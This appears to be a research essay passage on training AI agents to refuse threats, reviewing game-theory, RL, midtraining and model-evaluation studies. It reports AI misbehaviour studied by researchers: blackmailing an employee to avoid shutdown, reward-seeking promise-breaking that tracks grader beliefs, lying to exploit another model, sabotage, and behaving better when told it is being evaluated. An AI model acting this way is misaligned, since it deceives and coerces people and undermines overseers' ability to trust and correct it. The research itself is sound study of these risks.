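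Two variations ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents received information identifying their opponent at the start of each game, so they didn't have to infer it from play. In the other, they never met random players. For the predictive agents, this variation also replaced the pretraining games with random sequences of moves, so it doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of varied opponents. A second kind of agent, which learned from reward by a standard method without predictive pretraining, also reached cooperation in the mixed pool, so predictive pretraining wasn't essential. But when two extorters of this kind trained against each other, some fell back into defection.

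The first two steps matter most for threats. An agent that is good at finding the best reply to each opponent will yield to any opponent that seems determined enough. Freezing the model isn't enough alone to prevent this, since the agent in the second step was frozen and still gave in. The third step is harder to apply to threats, because two extorters in the prisoner's dilemma can both gain by settling on cooperation, but a threatener who backs off in the threat game gets nothing. The best a stubborn target can do is persuade the threatener to leave.

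### Training an agent to hold out

Chen and Fu looked for fixed strategies that make extortion unprofitable, which they call unbending. Against an unbending player, an extorter earns less the larger the share it demands, and does best by offering an equal split. Strategies that resemble tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, can have this property. Suppose a player always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and also does so a third of the time after the opponent defects. With the payoffs used above, the averages are:

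| Player's strategy | Opponent's strategy | Opponent's average | Player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Extort with *χ* = 2 | 3.29 | 2.14 |
| Forgiving tit-for-tat | Extort with *χ* = 2 | 2.45 | 1.73 |
| Forgiving tit-for-tat | Equal split | 3 | 3 |

A player who holds out loses 0.41 a round as long as the extorter persists. If the extorter notices that it is losing money and offers an equal split, the player gains 0.86 compared with giving in. Refusing threats involves the same tradeoff, including the risk that the other side never adapts.

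A search over whole strategies can find an unbending player. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) uses a strategy called PSO Gambler, which was found by particle swarm optimisation. This method tests many candidate strategies and moves them towards the ones that score best. PSO Gambler turned out to be unbending. It is a small example of the remedy of selecting whole policies by their results, because its policy is only a few cooperation probabilities in a game with two moves.

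Ordinary reinforcement learning on language models doesn't produce this kind of firmness. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from several families to play against themselves in three games, and all of them became greedy. Piche and colleagues then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how much training reinforces each action. Instead of just the action's advantage to the agent, *A*₁, it uses roughly

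*A*₁ + *β* × *A*₂ × (sum of the agent's own recent advantages),

where *A*₂ is the action's advantage to the opponent and *β* sets the strength of the new term. When the agent has been doing badly, the sum is negative and training favours actions that hurt the opponent. When it has been doing well, training favours actions that help the opponent. The agent therefore learns to retaliate and to reward good behaviour, even when doing so costs it something in that round. Applied to a series of threats, the extra term should favour refusal, because refusing hurts the threatener at a time when the target has been losing.

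In one game, two players each privately learned how much they valued some coins, exchanged free messages, and then proposed how many coins to take. Agents trained to maximise the two players' combined reward earned 17.5 a round against greedy agents, which earned 50.6. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned 26.2 against greedy agents, which earned 30.0, and they still cooperated with other Advantage Alignment agents.

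Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to exploit a frozen opponent, one that had stopped learning. The first opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model released by OpenAI in 2025, set to reason only briefly. The new agent learned to take advantage of it, partly by lying. In one exchange, it told the larger model that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved more coins, and the larger model accepted this. When the frozen opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent, the same kind of training taught the new agent to cooperate. A learner facing a frozen agent has to adapt to it, and a stable refusal policy is meant to make a threatener adapt in the same way.

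The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight training runs with Qwen 2.5 ended in greedy play, and all three with Olmo 3 broke down into malformed output. Training also requires knowing how each action affects the opponent's reward. A developer can supply that information in a simulation but would have to guess it for real extortionists.

### Models trained to negotiate

Studies from 2026 have trained language models to haggle in ordinary language, where refusing also has a cost. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to buy products from another language model. If the buyer had a budget *B*, the seller had a cost *C* and they agreed on a price *P*, the buyer's reward was

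(*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|.

The buyer got a reward of 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget. In some cases the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, so the buyer's best option was to walk away.

Before this training, models often gave in to bad offers within the first few turns or revealed their price limits. The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, which then led to a period of deadlock. With more training it learned when to concede and how to persuade, and its reward rose again. Liu and colleagues report that the trained buyer outperformed models more than ten times its size and remained effective against hostile sellers it hadn't trained with.

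*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) compares imitation with reinforcement learning in small models. When the models haggled over second-hand goods, supervised fine-tuning introduced useful bargaining moves and phrases. Reinforcement learning with PPO then taught the model when to commit, and the share of messages containing expressions such as "final offer" and "firm limit" rose to 13.3%. In a task where players divided items, the original model often conceded too much when it met resistance, while the trained one held on to the items it valued most.

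Reinforcement learning can therefore make a language model much less likely to give in to pressure. But these tasks reward firmness within the episode. A buyer that walks away from Liu and colleagues' seller gets 0, however hostile the seller is, whereas a target that refuses a threat risks the threatened harm. If the reward included a penalty for that harm, the same method could teach the model to give in. These negotiations don't test this, since the worst outcome is a lost deal or a bad price.

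### Refusing because a grader rewards it

Rewarding refusal directly would make up for what the model loses by refusing, but the model might become reward-seeking and refuse only when it expected a grader to approve. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used four snapshots from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

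To change what a snapshot believed about its grader, the researchers trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other described a grader that rewarded honesty and a leadership that wanted the task finished. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool on a programming task that they could finish only by using it.

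| Snapshot of o3 | Broke promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The pattern was similar in a second test, closer to coercion, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences about programming style. Across 14 evaluations, the snapshots increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, although the increase was weaker and less certain in some.

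Suppose a model's refusal of threats depended on its beliefs about the grader as strongly as the late snapshot's promises did. It would refuse 91% of threats if it thought the grader rewarded firmness, and 13% if it thought the grader rewarded completing the task. Of these two rates, only 91% would deter anyone in the threat game. If the model held each belief in half of its conversations and threateners couldn't tell which, its average refusal rate *r* would be 0.52, so it would attract threats and lose 20.4 on average.

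A threatener may find it hard to change such beliefs with a message. Højmark and colleagues trained on documents instead of putting instructions in the prompt, partly because they expected a model to disbelieve implausible claims in a prompt or treat them as a test. Further training is a more serious risk. A model that had learned to refuse threats for a grader's approval might next train on thousands of business tasks where the grader only checked whether the job was finished. It could conclude that graders now wanted the job done by any means, and start giving in to threats.

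## Experiments that instil a disposition without rewards

Developers can also shape a model's behaviour by choosing what it reads and imitates, without rewarding it for any result. Several studies published in 2026 found that this can work, at least until the model is later trained towards the opposite behaviour. Only one of them tested how models respond to threats.

### Models facing 101 threats

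Oesterheld and colleagues proposed a way to make threats less harmful. Bob gives his agent a "surrogate goal", so that it treats Alice burning $100 as just as bad as her spending $100 on advertisements against him. Alice can then threaten to burn her money instead, with the same chance of getting what she wants. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. With this goal, Bob would lose 4 on average in the threat game instead of 22 if his agent refused 60% of the time.

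To test the idea, the researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. Each scenario had three versions, each with a different threat: an ordinary one, a threat to burn money, and a pointless one, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The model had to recommend whether to give in, and the researchers collected 20 answers to each version.

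In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats. That would have made the test trivial, because a model that refuses every threat already treats both kinds alike. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore wrote a longer prompt, which instructed the model to maximise expected utility and to always give in to "highly effective threats". Its examples included a parent paying a kidnapper $50,000 and a company paying a hacker $10,000 to keep customer data private. With this prompt, the models' answers varied more.

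The yielding rates in the main experiment therefore partly reflect the prompt. The early trials suggest that some models started with a strong habit of refusing, and that a page of instructions could weaken it. Those instructions came from the person setting up the model, so a threatener might have less success with similar ones. The prompt also treated some warnings as threats. One of its examples was an employee who says he will join a competitor unless he gets a raise, though leaving may well be in his interest anyway.

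Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues think the cause is probably pretraining. Human writing contains very few pointless threats, and those that look pointless usually aren't. If someone in a text says "give me $100, or I'll bake nine loaves of extremely salty bread", the speaker probably has reason to think the other person wants to prevent this, so it is fairly reasonable to predict that the other person will pay.

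This is their guess, and they didn't check it on base models. Post-training that makes models accommodating could have the same effect. But the guess fits the earlier argument that a text predictor treats a threat as evidence about the person receiving it. Training on consequences should also correct the mistake it describes. In the threat game, the target loses nothing by refusing a pointless threat and loses 10 by yielding, so even a naive learner would learn to refuse. Until it did, its refusals would hardly deter threats, because the threatener loses so little by baking bread that the threat would stay profitable unless refusal were nearly certain.

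### Setting a refusal rate by example

In April 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete. They wanted it to give in to threats to burn money exactly as often as it had to the matching ordinary threats. They trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.

The training answers included step-by-step reasoning and came either from GPT-3.5 itself or from GPT-4. Because GPT-4 gave in at different rates, the researchers discarded some of its answers to match GPT-3.5's original rates. For example, if GPT-3.5 gave in 2 times out of 10 and GPT-4 gave in 5 times out of 10, they would discard GPT-4's concessions until 2 remained for every 8 refusals. For pointless threats, they kept only the refusals.

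A developer could use the same filtering to choose a model's refusal rate *r*. A model trained to imitate tends to copy the frequencies in its training data, so keeping 19 refusals for every concession should push *r* towards 0.95.

Fine-tuning matched the intended rates more closely than any other method tested, and far more closely than describing the surrogate goal in a prompt. The model's responses to ordinary threats hardly changed. The fine-tuned models generally did well on pointless threats, where the aim was to give in no more often than before. Training GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than training it on GPT-4's.

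Fine-tuning had a side effect in situations where money might burn but no one was making a threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. Across 1,216 of these situations, it changed the model's choices by about 9%. A method that first translated each money-burning threat into an ordinary one, then answered the translated version, changed them by only 1% to 5%.

These measurements are too coarse to show that a refusal policy would deter anyone. With 20 answers per scenario, a true refusal rate of 70% can easily come out as 60%, and the threat game's threshold lies between the two. Averages can also hide a large change in one scenario, which a threatener would look for. Oesterheld and colleagues equate a mean squared error of 0.001 with a typical change of about 3 percentage points, but across 32 test scenarios, the same error could come from one scenario that moved by 18 points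 while the others did not change.

They also tested transfer with a version in which carrying out the threat would be immoral in all 69 training scenarios and in none of the 32 test scenarios. In the paper's discussion, they rank the fine-tuned models as a group and draw no separate conclusion about this version. The test was fairly mild, since the format and the two possible answers stayed the same. The researchers also didn't train the model further, so the study can't show whether what it learned would have lasted.

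### Documents about well-behaved AI

A developer can add documents to a model's pretraining text instead of showing it what to answer. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text plus invented articles, lectures and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. The additions made up about 1% of the total.

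The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers intended. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and could secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The extra documents cut the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On questions from a textbook, for which nobody had written documents, the share fell from 40% to 6%. Filtering out most text about AI was less effective, cutting the share from 45% to 31%.

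The models then went through identical post-training, with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices before post-training | After, with no role given | After, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 13% | 9% |
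| Plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 27% | 21% |

The good examples still helped, but less than before. The last row is harder to explain, since the model that had read about misbehaving AI ended up better than the one that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. When they added documents about misbehaving AI only near the end of pretraining, the model ended up worse than the ordinary one. So it would be risky to assume that stories about people giving in to threats simply make a model more likely to give in.

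The models in this study were small and only had to choose between two written options. Kutasov and colleagues tried a similar approach at Anthropic with a more realistic test. An AI that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The test measures how often the AI blackmails him. The training combined stories about admirable AIs with documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. It cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

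Many of the stories showed an AI handling an ordinary difficult conversation and narrated what it was thinking and why. They weren't about blackmail. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, by contrast, stories alone had much less effect than documents about specific high-stakes choices. The researchers suspect that too much of the stories' text was plot and scenery, or that their small models couldn't apply a lesson from everyday fiction to a crisis.

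Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think the model was partly abandoning the character that safety training had taught it. Companies often give their agents names of their own, so *r* could drop if the model refused threats only when playing a character called Claude.

### Why reasons help

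Training a model on examples of good conduct was surprisingly ineffective. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted a temptation much like those the model was later tested on. Its average rate of misaligned behaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new transcripts by giving the AI extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and respect rules, and removed the instructions before training. The AI resisted temptation in these transcripts too, but it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%.

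A third set, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, worked even better for its size. Training on it produced test results as good as training on a set of test-like temptations 28 times as large, and led to better behaviour in a broader assessment. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misalignment rate was 19%.

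This suggests that training a model on thousands of transcripts in which an agent refuses threats might achieve little. It may work better to use transcripts in which an AI advises a blackmailed user and explains how being known to refuse prevents threats. But a model that refuses because of an argument may give in to a better-sounding one, and Schwarz's argument for paying the $1 blackmailer is quite persuasive.

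In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed more directly that documents can determine what a model learns from examples. They first trained two models on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One model's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both models on identical statements of the preferences. The first model went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

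The same approach worked on tests like Anthropic's blackmail scenario. Training on documents about the intended values, then on examples of good conduct, cut misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to this. Combining the two might also address the worry that examples of refusing threats would teach a model mere stubbornness, because documents about deterrence could give the intended reason for refusing.

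Li and colleagues also compared plain rules with rules that came with reasons. Models trained on plain rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful acts. One model did this 20% of the time, which fell to 12% when more detailed rules were added and to 2% when explanations were added. A model might get around a plain rule against giving in to threats just as easily, for instance by calling the ransom a settlement.

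### Making threats and resisting them

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether a model will blackmail someone, not whether it gives in to blackmail. Tice and colleagues likewise measured misbehaviour in general. A model could be too principled to threaten anyone and still pay a ransom, as many decent people would.

Some of the traits in these experiments might make a model easier to threaten. Kutasov and colleagues got their best transcripts with extra instructions that told the AI to object to unjust rules but ultimately let humans decide. That attitude is sensible towards the people an AI works for, but a model that took it towards anyone who made demands would be more likely to give in to threats.

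Other traits might also help a model refuse threats. Li and colleagues wrote documents that encouraged calm acceptance of being replaced, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. A model that doesn't mind being shut down has no reason of its own to yield to a threat of shutdown, so it doesn't need to reason about deterrence to refuse. But this acceptance wouldn't protect Bob, whose business would still be at risk.

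The studies therefore support the claim that selected text can change how a model acts in situations the text never described. Extending this claim to refusing threats is a reasonable guess. Refusing may be harder to teach than not blackmailing, because it has to hold up against someone looking for a way around it.

### What later reinforcement learning does

A disposition learned from text also has to last through the RL that usually follows. Kutasov and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment from the one that reduced blackmail to 19%. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on documents about the constitution, and then trained all four with RL on tasks meant to teach harmless behaviour. They report that the versions that were better behaved at the start remained better behaved than the others throughout.

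That is encouraging, but these rewards favoured the trait in question. Rewards for threatened agents may work against it, as they did in the experiments where learners learned to yield to exploitative opponents. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn to cheat if its training tasks encouraged cheating.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used roughly neutral rewards. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on either the good or the bad examples from the documents written by Tice and colleagues. They then applied RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions like the original ones, the model trained on good examples still did best, though by a smaller margin. In more realistic conversations, the two kinds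 of documents mostly led to similar behaviour, and when the models acted as agents, their average scores were about the same as those of a model trained on neither.

Blackmail was a partial exception. The model that had read good examples did best on that test, followed by the one that had read bad examples and then by a model that had read neither. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misbehaviour of any kind may make the issue more prominent to a model. If so, documents about threats might change how a model responds without teaching it the intended policy.

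The closest parallel to a refusal policy is an experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), set in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. The AI can follow a charter of fairness rules or choose the cheapest crew. Following the charter cost about 1.5 times as much on average, so it meant accepting an immediate loss, as refusing a threat does.

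One model was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. It then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and even less often when the charter's choice was more expensive.

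In ordinary conversation, the two versions seemed nearly the same. Both knew the charter and said about equally often that they preferred following rules to making a profit. A developer who only asked a model about its refusal policy could therefore miss a complete change in its behaviour. If refusal weakened in the same way, a threatener could also make the model yield by threatening greater harm.

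Baines and colleagues replaced the imitation stage with RL in a different model. The most profitable choice still followed the charter on every training task, so the rewards didn't favour profit over the charter. Even so, when the model answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised its rate of following the charter by only 8%, compared with 34% under imitation. When it reasoned first, the documents had a moderate effect, which shrank slightly during RL. The model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew.

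These results come from one invented task, usually with a single training run for each condition, and Baines and colleagues accept that AI companies may have better methods. The results still weaken the case for relying on text alone. Rewards can erode a disposition without opposing it, and a small amount of contrary data may reverse it. In a business agent's training, that data could be a few hundred examples of settling a dispute by paying whoever complained most aggressively.

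### An experiment on refusing threats

None of these researchers taught a model to refuse threats and then rewarded it for yielding. An experiment that did so could start with five copies of one base model. The first would be trained on documents about agents who refuse threats and explain why, then on examples of such refusals. The second would be trained only on the examples, without reasons. The third would be trained on documents about agents who give in, to test whether the content of the documents matters or only their subject. The fourth would be trained with a grader that rewards refusal, and the fifth would get no special training.

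The researchers would then measure *r* for each copy on real threats, and check how it handled pointless threats, warnings and hard bargains. They would need about 400 answers per scenario instead of 20 to tell 60% from 70% reliably. Each copy should control an account and decide whether to pay, because its stated policy may not match what it does. The researchers should also search for the wording that makes each copy most likely to yield.

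Each copy would then go through three kinds of RL in separate runs. One would consist of ordinary work without threats. Another would begin every episode with a threat and count only the immediate loss. The third would use long episodes in which threateners leave stubborn targets alone. Tracking *r* throughout would show which copies stayed above the threshold and for how long.

A slow decline wouldn't be enough to show that a disposition was stable, because a model that starts out refusing nearly every threat rarely tries yielding and so is slow to learn to yield. The researchers should therefore adjust the number of examples so that the copies trained with and without reasons start at the same *r*. If both then gave in equally fast, the reasons would have added no protection against rewards for yielding.

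## How finished models respond to threats

Until someone runs an experiment like that, the closest evidence comes from tests that put pressure on fully trained models. These tests measure the behaviour a threatener would encounter, but they are much worse at showing where it came from, because a finished model reflects the combined effects of pretraining, training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning.

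### Nuclear crises in which nobody gave ground

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side announced what it intended to do and then chose its actual move, without seeing the other side's choice. Of the 30 available actions, eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their positions before the crisis. The other 21 increased the pressure, from a diplomatic protest to an all-out nuclear attack.

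No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning to the pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. After one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

That looks like a refusal rate of about 0.75, which would stop all threats in the threat game. But the models kept making threats, and they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The scoring probably explains this. Whichever side took the stronger action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a side could gain territory by escalating even if its opponent didn't back down. That makes escalating more like a warning than a threat, so a reputation for refusing wouldn't stop it.

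The scoring also gave the models little reason to concede. A concession widened the gap and lost more territory, and the rules did not allow a negotiated settlement. A game ended when one side was far enough ahead or surrendered, when the turns ran out, or when both sides launched everything. The scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, the leader was told that allies would defect at any sign of weakness, and in another, that the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation". A player that only wanted to win would have avoided concessions whether or not it understood deterrence.

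Payne discusses a related objection, that the Cold War framing of the prompts led the models to behave as they did. He replies that the three models played very differently from the same prompts, and that each kept its style whichever country it led. This is a fair answer about style, but it doesn't explain the missing concessions, because those were the one thing all three models had in common.

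Even without this problem, Payne's models would lack a sound refusal policy, because a sound policy leaves room for compromise. The models conceded nothing in any of seven kinds of crisis, including ones where both sides stood to lose a great deal. Two players who never concede can end up in the situation Schelling feared, where neither is able to back down. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other's statements as highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and was over by turn 7.

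The models' firmness also depended on the situation. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly held back, and it lost all four of its games against other models. Its opponents noticed its restraint and escalated because of it. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its typical peak action rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening cities. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects. But someone who had seen GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have badly misjudged it in games with one, as Claude and Gemini both did.

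### Single decisions about escalation

Models look less warlike when they make a single decision than when they play against an opponent. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to advise real nuclear-armed states in 76 crises written by experts. The options ranged from no escalation to nuclear use. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers.

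These figures suggest that the competition for territory caused some of the aggression in Payne's games. They don't contradict Payne's figures, because "no escalation" isn't a concession and the test offered no way to concede.

The answers also varied a lot for reasons unrelated to strategy. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the options each time, and got the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

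*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models one fixed decision in a game between two invented countries and changed only the language of the prompt. Some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary. Several models refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch, but they all answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

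None of this measures *r*, but it does suggest that *r* could change with the language or framing of a threat.

### Holding out over a meeting

Scheduling a meeting is closer to the work that companies give agents. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) paired AI assistants whose users, two team leads in the same organisation, needed to meet for an hour. Each assistant could see only its own user's calendar. Each user's favourite slot clashed with something important in the other's day, and only one slot suited both. When the assistants negotiated normally, they reached a compromise in about 97% of runs.

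In the coercive version, the first assistant had instructions to get its user's favourite slot by applying pressure, without conceding or suggesting alternatives. It could put a review on the permanent record of the other assistant's user, or report the other assistant to administrators who might suspend it. It got the slot in 53.5% of runs, and 44.7% ended without a deal.

The three models that Smith and colleagues used as targets differed greatly, which these averages don't show. The researchers scored each outcome for the coercing assistant as 1 for its favourite slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly slot or no meeting. The last column below is based on those scores.

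| Target | Gave up the slot | No deal | Coercer's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 83% | about 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 26% | about 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79% | 20% | about 0.80 |

The first assistant earned about 0.5 from normal negotiation. A successful threat earned it about 0.5 more than that and a failed one about 0.5 less, so threatening broke even against a target that refused half the time. Sonnet 4.6 refused more than half the time, so an assistant that could tell it was facing Sonnet 4.6 would do better to negotiate normally. The other two models refused less than half the time, which made threatening them profitable.

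The true refusal rates may be lower. The coercive runs stopped after eight messages by mistake, while the other versions had up to twelve. Every coercive run that ended without a deal had reached the eight-message limit, so some of those targets might have given in if the conversation had continued.

It is also unclear how much of the yielding was a response to threats. Two of the six models playing the coercive assistant were Claude models, which hardly ever made a threat even when instructed to. In a separate version, the first assistant argued for its slot but could not punish the other. GPT-5.4 mini still gave up the slot in 62% of runs and Gemma in 47%. The rules of the two versions differed too much to isolate the effect of a threat by comparing them, but these two models evidently yield quite often even when the other assistant can only argue.

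Sonnet 4.6 behaved more selectively. It offered a slot that suited both users in 94% of runs when the other assistant only argued, but in 27% when the other assistant used coercion. This is roughly what a good refusal policy would look like, though the shorter conversations and the ban on discussing alternatives could account for some of the difference. Holding out also usually left the two users with no meeting.

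A model would have to recognise which proposals are threats before it could choose to compromise selectively. Karbing, Torr and Hammond examine how language models reason about this in *How LLMs Distinguish Threats from Offers*, which Smith and colleagues list as forthcoming.

Smith and colleagues also had the same three targets act as reviewers who had to approve or reject another agent's work. When the targets rejected the work after a threat, they usually identified the coercion and wrote that it had no bearing on their decision.

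### Small models against fixed extorters

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a cleaner test of extortion, though the models tested in it are much weaker. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters play 30-round games against four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous. In each round, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got 0.

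Jung and colleagues sorted the models into two groups. Llama and Gemma were "instruction-tuned", meaning their developers had trained them to follow instructions. The other three were "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They conclude that the instruction-tuned models complied passively and the reasoning models pursued short-term gains, although the results for individual models fit this pattern less neatly.

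| Model | Group | Extra cooperation with generous programs | Fall in cooperation after being exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning | 53 points | 93 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Reasoning | 33 points | 47 points |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Reasoning | 2 points | 9 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | 7 points | 14 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | −12 points | −28 points |

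(The third column compares cooperation rates against generous and extortionate programs. The last compares cooperation after a round in which both sides cooperated with cooperation after a round in which only the model did.)

Llama best fits the description of passive compliance, because it cooperated more with the extorters than with the generous programs, and more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. Gemma retaliated a little. Olmo was about as indiscriminate as Gemma, so the contrast between the groups comes almost entirely from Qwen and DeepSeek.

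Qwen's written reasoning shows why it defected. It assumed the opponent would cooperate with some probability *p*. Cooperating would earn 3*p* points on average and defecting would earn 4*p* + 1, which is always more. The calculation is correct for a single round, but it ignores how defecting affects what the opponent does next.

This mistake made Qwen look firm. Against the harsher extorter, a player who always cooperates averages about 1.9 points a round in the long run, while the extorter gets about 3.7, and a player who always defects gets 1. Qwen's defections therefore lowered its long-run score, and they couldn't improve the extorter's behaviour because the extorter was a fixed program. Qwen defected because it looked better in the short term, whereas a target that refuses in order to deter threats accepts an immediate loss to get better treatment later.

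The same habit would probably make a model pay a ransom, because once the threat has been made, paying leaves the model better off than refusing. So a model's firmness in the prisoner's dilemma is poor evidence of how it would respond to blackmail.

Jung and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt saying that the best move in a single round may not lead to the highest total score. This raised Qwen's extra cooperation with generous programs from 53 to 80 points, mostly because it kept cooperating with them for longer. It still stopped cooperating with extorters quickly. Llama hardly changed. Part of what looks like a model's disposition may therefore depend on whether the prompt mentions the future.

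### When the model makes the threat

Models can also make threats, and their behaviour in that role shows how they respond to expected consequences. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a study presented in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICML, used scenarios in which a model facing deactivation could blackmail the person responsible. The model's instructions included a probability, from 0 to 95%, that someone would audit its actions. Across three models (Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1), harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated probability rose. The models also mentioned the probability more in their reasoning.

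A target's refusal rate should deter threateners much like an audit rate, so the study gives some reason to think that models would make fewer threats against a target known to refuse. But these models were told the audit probability, whereas a threatener usually has to estimate how likely a target is to refuse.

Telling the models about harm to others had no consistent effect. In scenarios where misbehaviour would lead to layoffs in the engineering team or the deactivation of other AI agents, the models generally acknowledged these consequences and behaved about as before. If models give similarly little weight to harm that falls on someone else, Bob's agent might refuse Alice's threat simply because Bob's losses don't matter much to it. This would still deter Alice, but Bob's agent would also care too little about his interests when there was no threat.

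In the same study, when the prompt said that the scenario was an evaluation, Sonnet 4's harmful behaviour fell as far as it did under a high audit probability. R1's fell partway, and Opus 4's barely changed. Smith and colleagues note that they didn't control for whether their models suspected a test. A model that refuses threats when it thinks it is being tested might not refuse them in actual use.

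### Why a model may stand firm in one setting and yield in another

Much of the variation fits the simple explanation that models tend to do what looks best at the time, which doesn't require them to understand deterrence. In Payne's games, giving ground lost territory immediately, and in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more in the current round, so a short-sighted player would refuse in both. In the scheduling negotiation, refusing meant risking a bad review or a suspension, while giving in at least got the meeting booked, and two of the three targets usually gave in.

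This doesn't explain Llama, which cooperated with extorters even though this immediately left it worse off, or Sonnet 4.6, which usually refused to give in over the meeting. Llama may have been agreeable. Sonnet might have been following a principle about coercion, protecting its user's calendar, or waiting for an offer that never came. Smith and colleagues' outcome figures can't show which of these reasons applied, though they would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

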